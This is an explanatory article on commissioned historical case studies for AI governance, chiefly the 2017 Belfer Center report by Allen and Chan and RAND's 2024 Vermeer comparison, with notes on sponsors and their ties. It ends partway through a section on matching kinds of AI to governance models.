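# Commissioned case studies of past technologies for AI policy

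## What these programs are and who asks for them

People deciding how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) often look back to technologies that earlier governments struggled with, such as nuclear energy, aircraft, the internet or genetic engineering. Since about 2015, some officials, charitable funders, companies and research institutes have paid for or organised written studies of those technologies to get advice on AI. In each of these commissioned case studies, the author examines one or a few technologies, institutions or episodes, describes in detail how people tried to control them, and draws lessons for a policy question that the sponsor had in mind from the start.

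Commissioned case studies differ from academic history in that the question comes first. A historian of the atomic bomb mostly wants to know what happened and why, and can pursue whatever the archive turns up. Someone writing a commissioned study knows beforehand what the findings are for and leaves out whatever does not serve that purpose. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), Michael Vermeer of RAND, a large nonprofit research organisation in California, warns readers that he offers only details that illustrate common themes, not exhaustive histories. An official can read the result in an evening but has no easy way of knowing which details Vermeer left out, or whether they pointed to a different conclusion.

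A passing analogy gives much less detail than a case study. In a short post, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), three founders of the AI company, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human-level systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and inspects states to check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The three founders listed powers that an AI agency should have, including inspections, audits, safety tests and limits on deployment. They did not discuss how the IAEA got its powers or where its inspections have fallen short.

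A case study has to cover such matters, including where the comparison fails. *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, from AI Safety Fundamentals, excerpts a study of early nuclear diplomacy that lists many of these differences. For example, states paid for and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies build most AI. Outsiders can also detect a nuclear test without the tester's help, but progress in AI has no sign that is as visible.

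### Four terms

A *precedent* is a past technology or institution whose governance an author compares with that of AI, as the OpenAI founders did with the IAEA. *Case selection* is the rule, stated or not, by which the author decides which precedents to examine. Vermeer states that he chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from how governments and others had handled them, and also because the four differ considerably. This rule keeps the study close to the current debate, but it also means that a precedent nobody influential had mentioned stood little chance of being included.

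*Coding* means giving every case a value on a fixed list of traits or outcomes so that readers can compare the cases. An author might code nuclear weapons "high" for the resources they require and encryption software "low". A *dual-use* technology has civilian uses as well as military or harmful ones. The standard cautionary example is the Rolls-Royce Nene jet engine. Britain sold it to the Soviet Union in 1946 as a commercial export, and Soviet engineers copied it for the MiG-15 fighters that fought Western pilots over Korea.

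### How the work grew

The earliest studies came from people who worried about AI long before most governments did. In 2015 Katja Grace wrote a history for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, about the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried in the 1930s to persuade colleagues to keep their results on nuclear fission secret. She was interested in whether anyone can usefully reduce a technological risk before the technology exists. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) reports Grace's verdict that Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success at best.

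Two years later the question had reached the US intelligence community. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, written by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan at Harvard's Belfer Center and published in July 2017, compared four military technologies and made 11 recommendations for American agencies. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford, then produced a series of nuclear histories. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied 1940s plans to put atomic energy under international control, and Ord (2022) studied the making of the bomb. Hatz points out that these researchers all chose the early nuclear years, when people knew that something powerful was coming but had not yet decided what to do about it. The researchers saw AI as being at a similar point.

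Demand for these case studies rose sharply in 2023. OpenAI's post appeared on 22 May. Three weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea of a body like the IAEA, according to Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023). On 18 July he addressed the Security Council's first debate on AI. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions two other models that were being proposed within months: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets rules for air travel. The same paper complains that many people, including a UN advisory body of 39 experts, had listed institutions to imitate, but hardly anyone had looked closely at whether the models fitted.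 This complaint explains a good part of the later work.

Microsoft and RAND both took up that task. Microsoft says it brought a group of experts on international institutions to its Redmond headquarters for a day in October 2023. It announced the resulting book in May 2024 in *Global governance goals and lessons for AI* (2024). The book's subjects included the IAEA, the IPCC and ICAO. RAND's Vermeer published his comparison on 19 August 2024, citing Altman's suggestion of an IAEA-like body as one of the proposals that made the comparison worthwhile. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND followed in 2025 with a study of nuclear diplomacy.

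Other work was prompted less by talk of a world agency. In late 2022 two Washington think tanks held workshops on how other industries write their standards. One was CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the other was CNAS, the Center for a New American Security. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, offered to pay members of the public for case studies on much the same subject. Microsoft ran a second round in 2025, on how other fields test products for safety. In April of that year RAND published *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a workshop with the Long Run Institute, a group that applies business and economic history to present decisions. The proceedings came out of what SIERC's *New Report* describes as a two-year collaboration.

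| Sponsor or client | Date | Cases | Method | Form of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2015 | Szilárd and secrecy about fission | Single history | Report by Grace |
| Jason Matheny, then director of the intelligence research agency IARPA | July 2017 | Nuclear, aerospace, cyber, biotechnology | Comparison of four technologies against three policy goals | Belfer Center report |
| GovAI | 2021, 2022 | Plans for international control of atomic energy; the making of the bomb | Single histories | Reports by Zaidi and Dafoe and by Ord |
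| CSET and CNAS | Workshops 2022, report 2023 | Standards in finance, worker safety, cybersecurity, sustainable buildings and medical devices | Expert workshops | Workshop report |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2023 | Standards for companies and products in other industries | Paid open call | Separate written case studies |
| Microsoft | Workshop October 2023, book May 2024 | Institutions for aviation (ICAO), nuclear energy (IAEA), climate science (IPCC), particle physics (CERN), money laundering (FATF) and financial stability (FSB) | Cases by outside experts | Book |
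| RAND, with gifts from its supporters | August 2024 | Nuclear technology, the internet, encryption, genetic engineering | Comparison by traits | Report by Vermeer |
| RAND | 2025 | Failed and successful nuclear agreements | Single history | Report by Boudreaux and colleagues |
| RAND and the Long Run Institute | April 2025 | Past economic and social change, beside imagined futures with AI | Workshop | Proceedings by Lempert and colleagues |
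| Microsoft | 2025 | Safety testing in fields such as aviation, medical devices and pharmaceuticals | Cases by outside experts | Series of case studies |

### Who pays, and what the money may do

The Belfer study is the clearest example of work for a client. Allen and Chan wrote it on behalf of Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity. The agency funds research that might help US intelligence, at more than 500 universities, companies and laboratories by Matheny's count at a Belfer Center event. Such a client gives authors a definite reader who can act on their advice, and Allen and Chan accordingly direct their recommendations to specific bodies, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Council. But a client also has interests, and the study's fifth recommendation is more money for basic AI research at four agencies,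 including IARPA. Plenty of people with no tie to IARPA would have given the same advice in 2017, but readers should still know that the study was written for its director.

Gifts and grants leave the author freer, at least formally. Vermeer reports that gifts from RAND supporters paid for his study. RAND states that its publications do not necessarily reflect its sponsors' opinions, and it has its reports peer reviewed. But the phrase "RAND supporters" does not identify the donors, so an outsider cannot check whether any of them had a stake in the answer. Karnofsky's open call was more direct, since he both wanted the case studies and offered to pay for them.

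Microsoft organised its own studies. It says it found its authors through research and referrals from colleagues, and it chose experts who had studied the institutions or worked in them. They brought knowledge that a policy analyst reading up on six organisations would lack. Microsoft also builds and sells AI, and the rules under discussion would bind it. In announcing the book, it gave as one reason for global governance that national rules on AI should fit together. That is a sensible aim, but it would also suit a firm that sells in many countries. All six institutions that Microsoft names still operate, so the studies can teach a good deal about how such bodies work but much less about why others were never established.

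### Jason Matheny and Open Philanthropy

Several of these sponsors are more closely connected than they appear in the table. In January 2019, about a year and a half after the Belfer study, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to Georgetown University to launch CSET under Matheny. Muehlhauser (2019) announced the launch that February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. CSET's *Jason Matheny* page now lists him among its alumni as founding director. He then led White House policy on technology and national security before RAND (2022) named him its president and chief executive from 5 July 2022. He still held the post on 24 April 2026 (RAND 2026). RAND's *Leadership* page also lists Meghan O'Sullivan, the present director of the Belfer Center, as a trustee.

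Open Philanthropy continued to fund Matheny's work after he moved to RAND. After a first gift in April 2023, it gave $10.5 million, then $2.5 million, then $6 million, all to be spent at Matheny's discretion. Part of the $10.5 million and $2.5 million went to a fund for research on emerging technology that policymakers could use. Matheny assigned the $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, where Vermeer wrote his report. The $6 million came after a gift made in July 2024, so it probably arrived too late to pay for the report, which RAND published in mid-August.

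These ties affect how much weight to put on agreement between the studies. If a Belfer report, a CSET workshop and a RAND comparison all recommend the same thing, three institutions have endorsed it, but Matheny was the client for the Belfer report and has led both CSET and RAND, and Open Philanthropy has funded CSET and RAND. These ties are not evidence that Matheny or Open Philanthropy steered anyone's conclusions.

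### What the sponsors wanted to know

A sponsor's question largely determines which cases are studied. Matheny wanted advice on national strategy, so Allen and Chan looked at technologies that had changed American military power. Their three goals were to preserve US technological leadership, support peaceful and commercial use, and reduce the risk of catastrophe. A sponsor with a different concern would probably not have included stealth aircraft, which they use to show that well-aimed investment can produce a lasting military advantage.

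Microsoft's first round concerned international institutions, as did much of the nuclear work at GovAI and RAND. These studies were meant to inform an open debate over whether to create a new world body for AI or adapt an existing one. *International AI Institutions*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of such proposals, includes plans to give the G20 group of large economies a coordinating committee for AI and to change the mandate or composition of a body that belongs to UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. A case study can help with that choice by showing what an existing institution does in practice. Trevor Findlay, who wrote on the IAEA for Microsoft, noted that the nuclear industry had little involvement in the agency until recently. A similar agency for AI would have to involve industry more, because companies hold most of the expertise.

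Microsoft's second round covered rules for pre-deployment testing (what a developer must check before it may sell a product) and post-market monitoring (how regulators and firms watch for harm once people are using it). The requests from Karnofsky and the CSET and CNAS workshops were about standards, meaning documented requirements for a product, process or company, whether voluntary or legally binding. Medical devices and building codes were more useful cases for these requests than the atomic bomb.

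Vermeer's readers were policymakers who did not yet know what kind of AI they would be governing, so he gave them conditional advice. If AI turns out to be dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, something like the nuclear system may suit it. If the risks are small, the looser governance of the internet may be enough. The RAND and Long Run Institute workshop was even further from proposing a particular rule. According to a summary by the Irish research centre CEPH, its organisers wanted to try out a method that combined history with backcasting, in which participants imagine a future and work backwards to the decisions that would lead to it.

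## The Belfer Center study of 2017: four technologies scored against three goals

Allen and Chan picked four technologies that had already changed how the United States fights. They described each by the same five traits, graded how well the US government had managed it, and drew five lessons for AI. This design let them compare the atomic bomb with the computer virus, which a history of one technology cannot do, but it also made the results depend heavily on a few one-word judgements.

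### A client's request, and probably a student project

Matheny asked for a "whole of government" approach, so Allen and Chan addressed the Pentagon, the State Department, the intelligence agencies and the civilian science funders as well as his own agency, IARPA, which could have acted on very little of their study. In the Belfer Center's *The Public Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a public conversation at Harvard, Matheny said that IARPA has no in-house researchers and that the outside work it funds takes at least five years to produce results. He said officials could call IARPA to learn the state of a science, but it couldn't give them a solution within a month because the grant alone would take that long.

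The study very likely began as coursework. Students in Harvard's master's program in public policy finish with an applied thesis, for which they work with a client organisation and develop recommendations for it, according to the Harvard Kennedy School's *Policy Analysis Exercise (PAE)*. Allen took that degree jointly with an MBA, and his CNAS biography, *Gregory C. Allen*, says his master's thesis won a Belfer Center award. The biography does not name the thesis, but Allen and Chan had a client and produced recommendations, and they thank Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security. Bunn led the seminar for students of international affairs in 2015 and announced that year's prizes for these projects, according to a Belfer Center press release.

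The report was probably a student project, but it had Harvard advisers, drew on dozens of interviews, and was listed among the Belfer Center's featured research of 2017. Its likely origin helps explain its shape. A thesis of this kind has to end in recommendations, whether or not the history clearly supports any. Two people also had to cover four fields, each with its own specialist historians, and their report came to 132 pages.

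### Profiles and approaches

Allen and Chan focused on the early decades of each technology's military use, when officials still had to guess what it would do. They first profiled each technology on five traits: destructive potential, cost, complexity, dual-use potential, and the difficulty of espionage and monitoring.

These traits affect which policies can work. If a weapon is very expensive and takes thousands of engineers to build, only a few states will have it, and a treaty among them may be enough. Civilian uses make control harder, because a rule that stops a rival's army from getting a component may also stop an airline or a hospital. If a government cannot see what others are building, it cannot check whether they are keeping to a treaty, and it may race to match a rival program that does not exist.

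Each case then received a label for how the US government had approached it. The last column of the table gives some of the history behind each label.

| Technology | Label | What the US government did |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | All-out government effort | Built the wartime bomb plants at public expense; from 1946 a federal commission held a monopoly |
| Aerospace | Public-private partnership | Paid for research and bought aircraft from private manufacturers |
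| Cyber | "Seeding and harvesting" | Funded early computers and networks, such as the ARPANET of 1969, then drew on the industry that grew out of them |
| Biotechnology | Voluntary restraint | Gave up offensive biological weapons in 1969 while civilian research went on |

The study gives the American approach to each of the four technologies a different label, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the policy from those of the technology. If American computing did well, that may be because the government paid for the early research and then left companies to develop it. It may also be because software is cheap to copy and useful to nearly everyone, and would have spread under almost any policy. A comparison with the Soviet Union would have helped, since it had the same technologies and managed most of them quite differently, but Matheny needed advice for the American government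 and the study graded only American policy.

### Twelve grades

Allen and Chan finished by grading each of the four technologies against the three goals of US leadership, peaceful use and protection from catastrophe. Of the 12 resulting cells, they marked five as successes, four as partial successes, two as partial failures and one as not applicable. They gave no outright failures.

The nuclear case shows how much judgement each grade requires. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945 and lost its monopoly in August 1949, years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely, partly because spies had passed the design to Moscow. If leadership means a monopoly, the United States failed after four years, but if it means having the larger and more advanced arsenal, the next two decades count as a success.

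Peaceful use is also hard to grade. Congress first shut private companies out of atomic energy, then let them in with a new law in 1954. The first full-scale American power station devoted to civilian use opened in 1957. The United States also helped other countries start civilian programs. India used plutonium from one such program, built around a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, for its first nuclear explosion in 1974. Sharing this technology therefore counts toward the goal of peaceful use but against that of preventing catastrophe.

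No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That is the outcome that matters most, so a grade for avoiding catastrophe would be high if it were based on what happened. It would be a good deal lower if it were based on how much risk the government ran. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a major disaster. The grade based on risk is more useful for AI, because policymakers cannot count on the same luck.

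A scale with so few steps hides these choices. Two careful readers could agree on every fact about the bomb and still grade it differently. This matters more for a reader who adds up the cells and concludes that American policy on new weapons usually works than for one who treats the scorecard as a summary of the authors' opinions.

The choice of cases also raises the grades. Allen and Chan looked for "transformative" military technologies, so they left out expensive ones that transformed nothing. The United States spent some 15 years trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber before President Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961. Including it might have taught officials how to recognise a promising technology that will disappoint, as any particular military use of AI could.

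*Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (CNAS, 2018), which Allen co-wrote a year after the Belfer report, argues that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than like a nuclear device or a battleship, and recommends looking to the industrial revolutions instead. This is less of an objection to the Belfer study's use of computing and aviation, which are broad technologies with enormous civilian industries and much closer to electricity than the bomb is. It does weaken any advice that depends mainly on the nuclear case, since nobody ever had to decide whether to ban electricity, and governments regulated its uses one at a time.

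### Why AI might be the "worst-case scenario"

Allen and Chan then profiled AI and concluded that it could be a "worst-case scenario" because of its combination of traits. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city, but it costs so much and requires such distinctive materials that few states have one. Hostile software is cheap and easy to hide, but no cyberattack has killed nearly as many people as a nuclear bomb. Biological weapons come closest to having every bad trait, though in the decades the study covers, making and reliably delivering them still took a large state program.

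They feared that AI might offer governments no such relief. They rated its destructive potential high because it would improve autonomous weapons and espionage, and they also mentioned the more speculative danger of systems far more capable than people. Cost and complexity varied, because frontier research needed scarce talent, data and computing power, while anyone could copy a finished program for almost nothing. Dual-use potential was high because armies and companies would use much the same hardware and compete for the same engineers. Monitoring would be hard, since a laboratory working on a weapon might look just like one working on a shopping site.

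The Belfer Center summary gives two examples of what low cost could lead to. Drones built for long-distance parcel delivery might give weak states and armed groups a precision strike capability that had belonged to major powers. Sustained intrusions into computer networks, which required many skilled people in 2017, might become mostly automatic and be sold on the black market.

The study said only that AI had the potential to be the worst case, and that precautions might still change that. This caution is needed because the profile is a forecast. The histories of the four older technologies explain why a cheap, destructive and easily hidden technology would be hard to govern, but they provide no evidence that AI will have these traits.

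### The five lessons and their evidence

The study's first lesson is that radical technology produces radical ideas about policy. Allen and Chan expected governments to consider measures as extraordinary as those of the early nuclear decades. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed to hand the most dangerous parts of atomic energy to an international authority. In 1950 its Secretary of the Navy publicly argued for starting a war to secure peace, and the White House disavowed his remarks.

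The same lesson contains a much bolder claim, that the effect of AI on national security will be "revolutionary, not merely different". The four cases cannot establish this, because Allen and Chan chose them for having been revolutionary. A 2019 report by the US Congressional Research Service, with the same title as their study, described a wider range of opinion. A few analysts expected little effect, while most expected one that was at least evolutionary and perhaps revolutionary. Allen and Chan's claim was within this range of respectable opinion, at the confident end.

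Their second lesson is that arms races are sometimes unavoidable but governments can manage them. The evidence is the 1899 Hague peace conference, which banned dropping explosives from the air. Allen told Wired magazine that armed forces had "essentially come to the same conclusion" about AI as their predecessors had about aircraft, in remarks that CNAS (2017) reprinted. He and Chan think preventing wider military use of AI is probably impossible, and they recommend trying to manage it safely and effectively instead.

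The Hague ban is weaker evidence than it sounds. It was agreed before anyone had flown a powered aeroplane, covered balloons and "similar" new methods, applied only to wars in which every belligerent had joined it, and was due to last five years. When diplomats renewed it in 1907, France, Germany and Russia were among the powers that stayed out, and Italian airmen were dropping bombs on Libya by 1911. The episode shows that states will let a temporary ban lapse once the weapon becomes useful, but it is weak evidence about a permanent ban with inspections, because nobody tried one.

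Allen and Chan support their third lesson, that government must both promote and restrain commercial activity, with the sale of the Nene jet engine to the Soviet Union. The example supports only the case for restraint, and it was a British mistake in a study that otherwise grades American policy. Their argument for promotion rests on the present-day observation that the United States gains an enormous advantage from having the largest digital technology industry. They also noticed tension between the government and some leading AI laboratories. Events in 2018 proved them right, when thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon program for analysing drone footage and Google let the contract run out.

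Lesson 5 is that a country's interests change along with the technology. (Lesson 4, on safety organisations, needs a longer test and follows below.) The United States built up a large biological weapons program after 1942 and abandoned it in 1969. Allen and Chan attribute the reversal to the falling cost and complexity of such weapons. A country with nuclear weapons gains little from a cheap alternative and loses a lot if poorer enemies copy it. That was part of the reasoning at the time, alongside doubts about whether the weapons would work in battle and public anger over chemical warfare. American restraint did not lead to Soviet restraint, as the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own program.

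This is the most original of the five lessons, because it treats a technology's profile as something a government can influence. The other example is stealth aircraft, which shifted the advantage towards the attacker because radar could hardly detect them. Allen and Chan suggest asking which kinds of military AI would favour a rich country with a large technology industry, and which would mostly help its weaker opponents.

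Lessons 2 and 5 are in tension. In Lesson 2, states could not resist a useful weapon, while in Lesson 5 a superpower gave up a whole class of weapons because their existence was against its interests. The study leaves room for both by rejecting a general ban on military AI while asking the government to examine which applications a treaty might restrict. It does not provide a way to tell in advance whether a given application will turn out like the bomber or like the anthrax bomb. The 1969 case suggests one test, whether the strongest states would be better off if nobody had the application.

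### Did safety organisations help in every case?

The fourth lesson is the study's most specific causal claim. Allen and Chan write that "across all cases" safety improved when the government created formal organisations to improve it and gave them the resources they needed. By resources they mean money, materials, talented people, authority, and enough access to win fights inside the bureaucracy. They add that the government dealt with some risks better than others.

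Aviation supports them best. A branch of the Commerce Department began licensing pilots and aircraft in the 1920s. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, Congress created a stronger agency to control the airspace. Flying became far safer in the following decades. Better engines, radar and navigation account for part of that improvement, but the agency's rules made airlines adopt much of this equipment.

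The nuclear record is more awkward. The Atomic Energy Commission, founded in 1946, was responsible for both promoting atomic power and keeping it safe. Critics came to believe that promotion was undermining safety, and in 1974 Congress split the commission up. For weapons, engineers at the national laboratories designed locks and safer detonators, sometimes against resistance from officers who feared that a locked bomb might fail when they needed it. Allen and Chan have this kind of dispute in mind. But serious accidents with bombers also became rarer because the Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed planes in the air in 1968, after a crash in Greenland.

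Cyber fits the lesson worst. In 1988, after a student's program had disabled thousands of machines, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded a national centre to coordinate responses to computer attacks. Other offices followed, with growing budgets. Yet in 2015 the government admitted that intruders had taken the background investigation records of about 21.5 million people. The National Security Agency (NSA) was responsible for both protecting sensitive networks and breaking into foreign ones. In May 2017, two months before the Belfer report came out, criminals used an attack tool stolen from the NSA to lock up computers around the world, including those of British hospitals. Things might have been worse without the safety bodies, but it is hard to call this an improvement in outcomes.

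Biotechnology offers little evidence in either direction. In 1974, scientists themselves called for a pause in some genetic engineering experiments, and the National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines two years later. No disaster followed, but researchers soon concluded that most of these experiments were less dangerous than they had feared. The record on deliberate misuse is worse. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

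The lesson as worded is also difficult to refute, because a defender can attribute any organisation's failure to a lack of the necessary authority or resources. A narrower version is more defensible, namely that a safety body helps when it can overrule the people who want performance and has no duty to promote the technology it polices. This version would affect the report's own advice, since Allen and Chan want the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies to set up internal AI safety organisations. These would benefit from being close to the systems they had to check, but they would answer to the same leaders who wanted the systems deployed.

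### From lessons to recommendations

Allen and Chan's summary lists the lessons and the 11 recommendations separately, so a reader has to work out which supports which. The table gives the closest match for each.

| Goal | Recommendation | Closest support |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 1. Pentagon war games to find disruptive uses of AI | Lesson 1, but mostly a forecast |
| Leadership | 2. Pentagon funding for varied long-term analysis of AI | Lessons 1 and 5 |
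| Leadership | 3. Research spending on areas that give lasting advantages and reduce key risks | Lesson 5 (stealth aircraft) |
| Leadership | 4. Heavy investment in "counter-AI", for attack and defence | A forecast |
| Peaceful use | 5. More money for basic AI research at four agencies | Lesson 3 and the cyber case |
| Peaceful use | 6. A formal Pentagon request for information on dual-use AI | Lesson 3 (the Nene engine) |
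| Peaceful use | 7. More resources for In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' nonprofit investment firm | Lesson 3 |
| Catastrophic risk | 8. A study of which AI applications treaties should restrict | Lessons 2 and 5 |
| Catastrophic risk | 9. Dedicated AI safety organisations in defence and intelligence | Lesson 4 |
| Catastrophic risk | 10. DARPA research on fail-safe AI and on trade-offs between safety and performance | Lesson 4 |
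| Catastrophic risk | 11. Technical defences against AI-made forgeries, explored by the standards agency NIST and the NSA | A forecast |

Allen and Chan could have made recommendations 4 and 11 without studying any earlier technology. Both follow from their expectations that opponents would use AI and that fake audio and video would soon be cheap and convincing enough to damage trust in many institutions. The advice on forgery was still among the best in the report, even though it didn't depend on a precedent.

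The recommendations are also much milder than the diagnosis. The report compares AI to nuclear weapons and warns of extraordinary measures, but it mainly recommends studies, war games and research money. Only the ninth recommendation would create new organisations. A kind reading is that its authors distrusted hasty, radical policies and thought that officials who do not yet understand a technology should begin by finding out more. But a government could have accepted nearly all of this advice without deciding the hard questions, such as which uses of AI it would give up and what it would want from its rivals in return.

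### What happened afterwards

Much of what Allen and Chan asked for did happen, though it is difficult to say how much of it happened because of them. Allen later worked on AI strategy, governance and ethics at the Pentagon, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Gregory Allen Bio* (2023). The long-term analysis in the second recommendation came partly from Matheny's CSET and partly from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and whose *Interim Report* also advised on steps the government could take at once. DARPA has invested more than $2 billion in over 30 AI programs since 2018, The Cipher Brief reports, including SemaFor, which develops tools for spotting manipulated video, audio and pictures. But DARPA had started an earlier program on faked media before the Belfer report appeared. The assumption that has held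 up worst is that AI might be cheap and leave few physical traces. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres, as Columbia SIPA's *Securing AI Infrastructure for U.S. Strategic Leadership* (2026) recounts. Buildings on that scale show up in satellite pictures, and the specialised chips inside them come from so few manufacturers that the United States has been able to restrict their export since 2022. Copying and running a finished model is still cheap by comparison. On cost and monitoring, building the most advanced AI now looks more like the nuclear case than Allen and Chan expected, but a model already in circulation looks more like the cyber case.

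## RAND's comparison of 2024: matching kinds of AI to four governance models

Allen and Chan gave AI a single profile, but Vermeer expects it to take several forms that may need different rules. He describes how governments, companies and scientists handled nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, and says which of these governance models would suit which kind of AI, rather than choosing the one technology that AI most resembles.

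The report covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. RAND presented it as the first in a series called "What Is AI Like?", but does not seem to have published another under that name. RAND's 2025 nuclear history covers one of the four cases in more detail.

### Why these four cases

Three of the four models already had influential supporters when Vermeer wrote. He cites Altman's call for an agency like the IAEA, a 2023 statement in favour of openness in AI published by Mozilla, and calls for a pause in AI research like the one that genetic engineers observed in the 1970s. Nobody he names wants to govern AI as the US government once governed encryption. Unlike the others, the encryption case serves as a warning, and it is the most directly relevant of the four to what the US government did in 2026.

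He defines a governance failure as an outcome that people broadly consider bad and that results from a breach of existing controls. The definition fits a scientist who breaks the rules on editing human embryos, but it fits encryption badly because much of the damage there came from companies that obeyed the rules and sold weak products. It also doesn't cover harm that occurs where nobody has made any rules, which makes a lightly governed technology such as the internet look better.

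### The four histories

In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. Governments concentrated on things that inspectors could count or instruments could detect, mainly nuclear material, test explosions and missiles. They also guarded secrets, but a leaked secret could not be taken back, and a determined country could repeat the research. American protection also encouraged restraint, because it gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less need for their own nuclear weapons.

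The US government mostly gave up control of the internet over time. The Pentagon paid for the early research, and other federal agencies built networks using the results. In 1995 the National Science Foundation, which funds American academic research, stopped paying for the main network it had run and left private companies to take over. Volunteer engineers in bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) write the technical standards, circulating drafts that anyone may criticise. The drawback of this freedom became clear when the IETF refused a US government request to change its protocols so that officials with legal authority could read communications more easily.

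Vermeer uses the internet to illustrate the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. A technology is easy to change when it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is hard to change. For example, a different design for the system that translates website names into numerical addresses might have made censorship harder for authoritarian governments, but its designers were focused on other problems.

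Until the 1970s, hardly anyone outside government used encryption. Then publicly funded academics invented public key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. The NSA feared losing access to foreign communications and tried to get their funding stopped. Someone at the agency warned a society of engineers that its conference on the subject would break arms export law. After bad press and congressional hearings, the NSA began talking to universities in 1979. The two sides agreed that some security review of research was legitimate but should have limits.

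The agreement broke down as online commerce grew. The government classed encryption as a munition and restricted exports of strong products unless a spare key was kept for authorised requests, but banks, shops and hospitals needed strong encryption. In 1996 a report from the National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that wider use would do more good than harm. Within a few years, legislation and free-speech lawsuits had helped to end most of the controls. The users who worried the NSA most had found strong encryption anyway. American companies had lost sales to foreign ones, and the weak "export-grade" versions were still causing security flaws in 2015.

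Vermeer contrasts two attempts at restraint in genetic engineering. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that modified microbes might escape and cause cancer. They called for a pause in experiments in 1974, and academic and industrial laboratories worldwide observed it. In 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists, officials and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work could resume under restrictions, with stricter containment for riskier experiments.

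The later attempt concerned CRISPR, a more precise method of editing genes. Scientists asked one another not to make heritable changes to human embryos until they had agreed on how to do so safely and ethically. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies from edited embryos. He had broken Chinese regulations and went to prison for three years. Other researchers had known of his work and had not stopped him. Prominent scientists then proposed a global moratorium, but other equally prominent scientists opposed it.

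### Consensus, physical assets and partnership

According to Vermeer, governance works best when the people involved share norms about how to develop and use a technology. In his histories, agreement and success appeared and disappeared together, but this does not show that one caused the other. In 1975 there was hardly a biotechnology industry to object to a pause, and in 1979 few companies sold encryption. The agreements may have held because little money was at stake, and weakened once there was more to lose. If so, AI is starting from a much worse position, because its developers already compete for enormous revenues. Vermeer notes that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development had little effect, even on many of the people who signed it.

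His claim about physical assets is better supported. Governments can count centrifuges and inspect laboratories, but they struggled to stop the spread of an encryption program that anyone could copy. Governments also use secrecy and patents all the time, but he argues that such tools are rarely enough and that successful systems tend to rely mainly on something tangible.

Partnership between government and the private sector is the weakest theme, mainly because the word covers such different arrangements. In the internet case, the government provided funding and then withdrew. For genetic engineering, the National Academies gave worried scientists a trusted place to work out guidelines. The NSA also had a partnership of sorts with universities, until companies felt shut out of decisions that affected their business. All three examples support Vermeer's modest conclusion that governments should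 expect to need private cooperation and prepare for it early, but they offer much less guidance on what form it should take.

### The table of traits

Vermeer compares the cases on four traits:

| Case | Security or safety risks | Dual use | High barriers to competing in development | Controllable physical assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Falling over the years | Yes |
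| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Several answers in the table depend on when the technology is assessed. The internet gets a "No" for risk because its builders foresaw no overt danger to life or national security. A careful official in 1974 would have given the same answer and learned only much later that the network could expose power stations and hospitals to attack. A low risk rating for a new kind of AI could prove wrong in the same way.

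The "No" for genetic engineering under dual use is harder to accept. Vermeer says he is describing policy at the time of Asilomar and treating biological weapons separately. But the secret Soviet weapons program was starting to use the same techniques by then, even though Soviet scientists had joined the consensus at Asilomar. Including that program would change the answer to "Yes" and make Asilomar look like a success in laboratory safety that did nothing about deliberate misuse.

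### Which AI suits which model

The table has no row for AI. Instead Vermeer describes three situations that policymakers might face and names the closest precedent for each.

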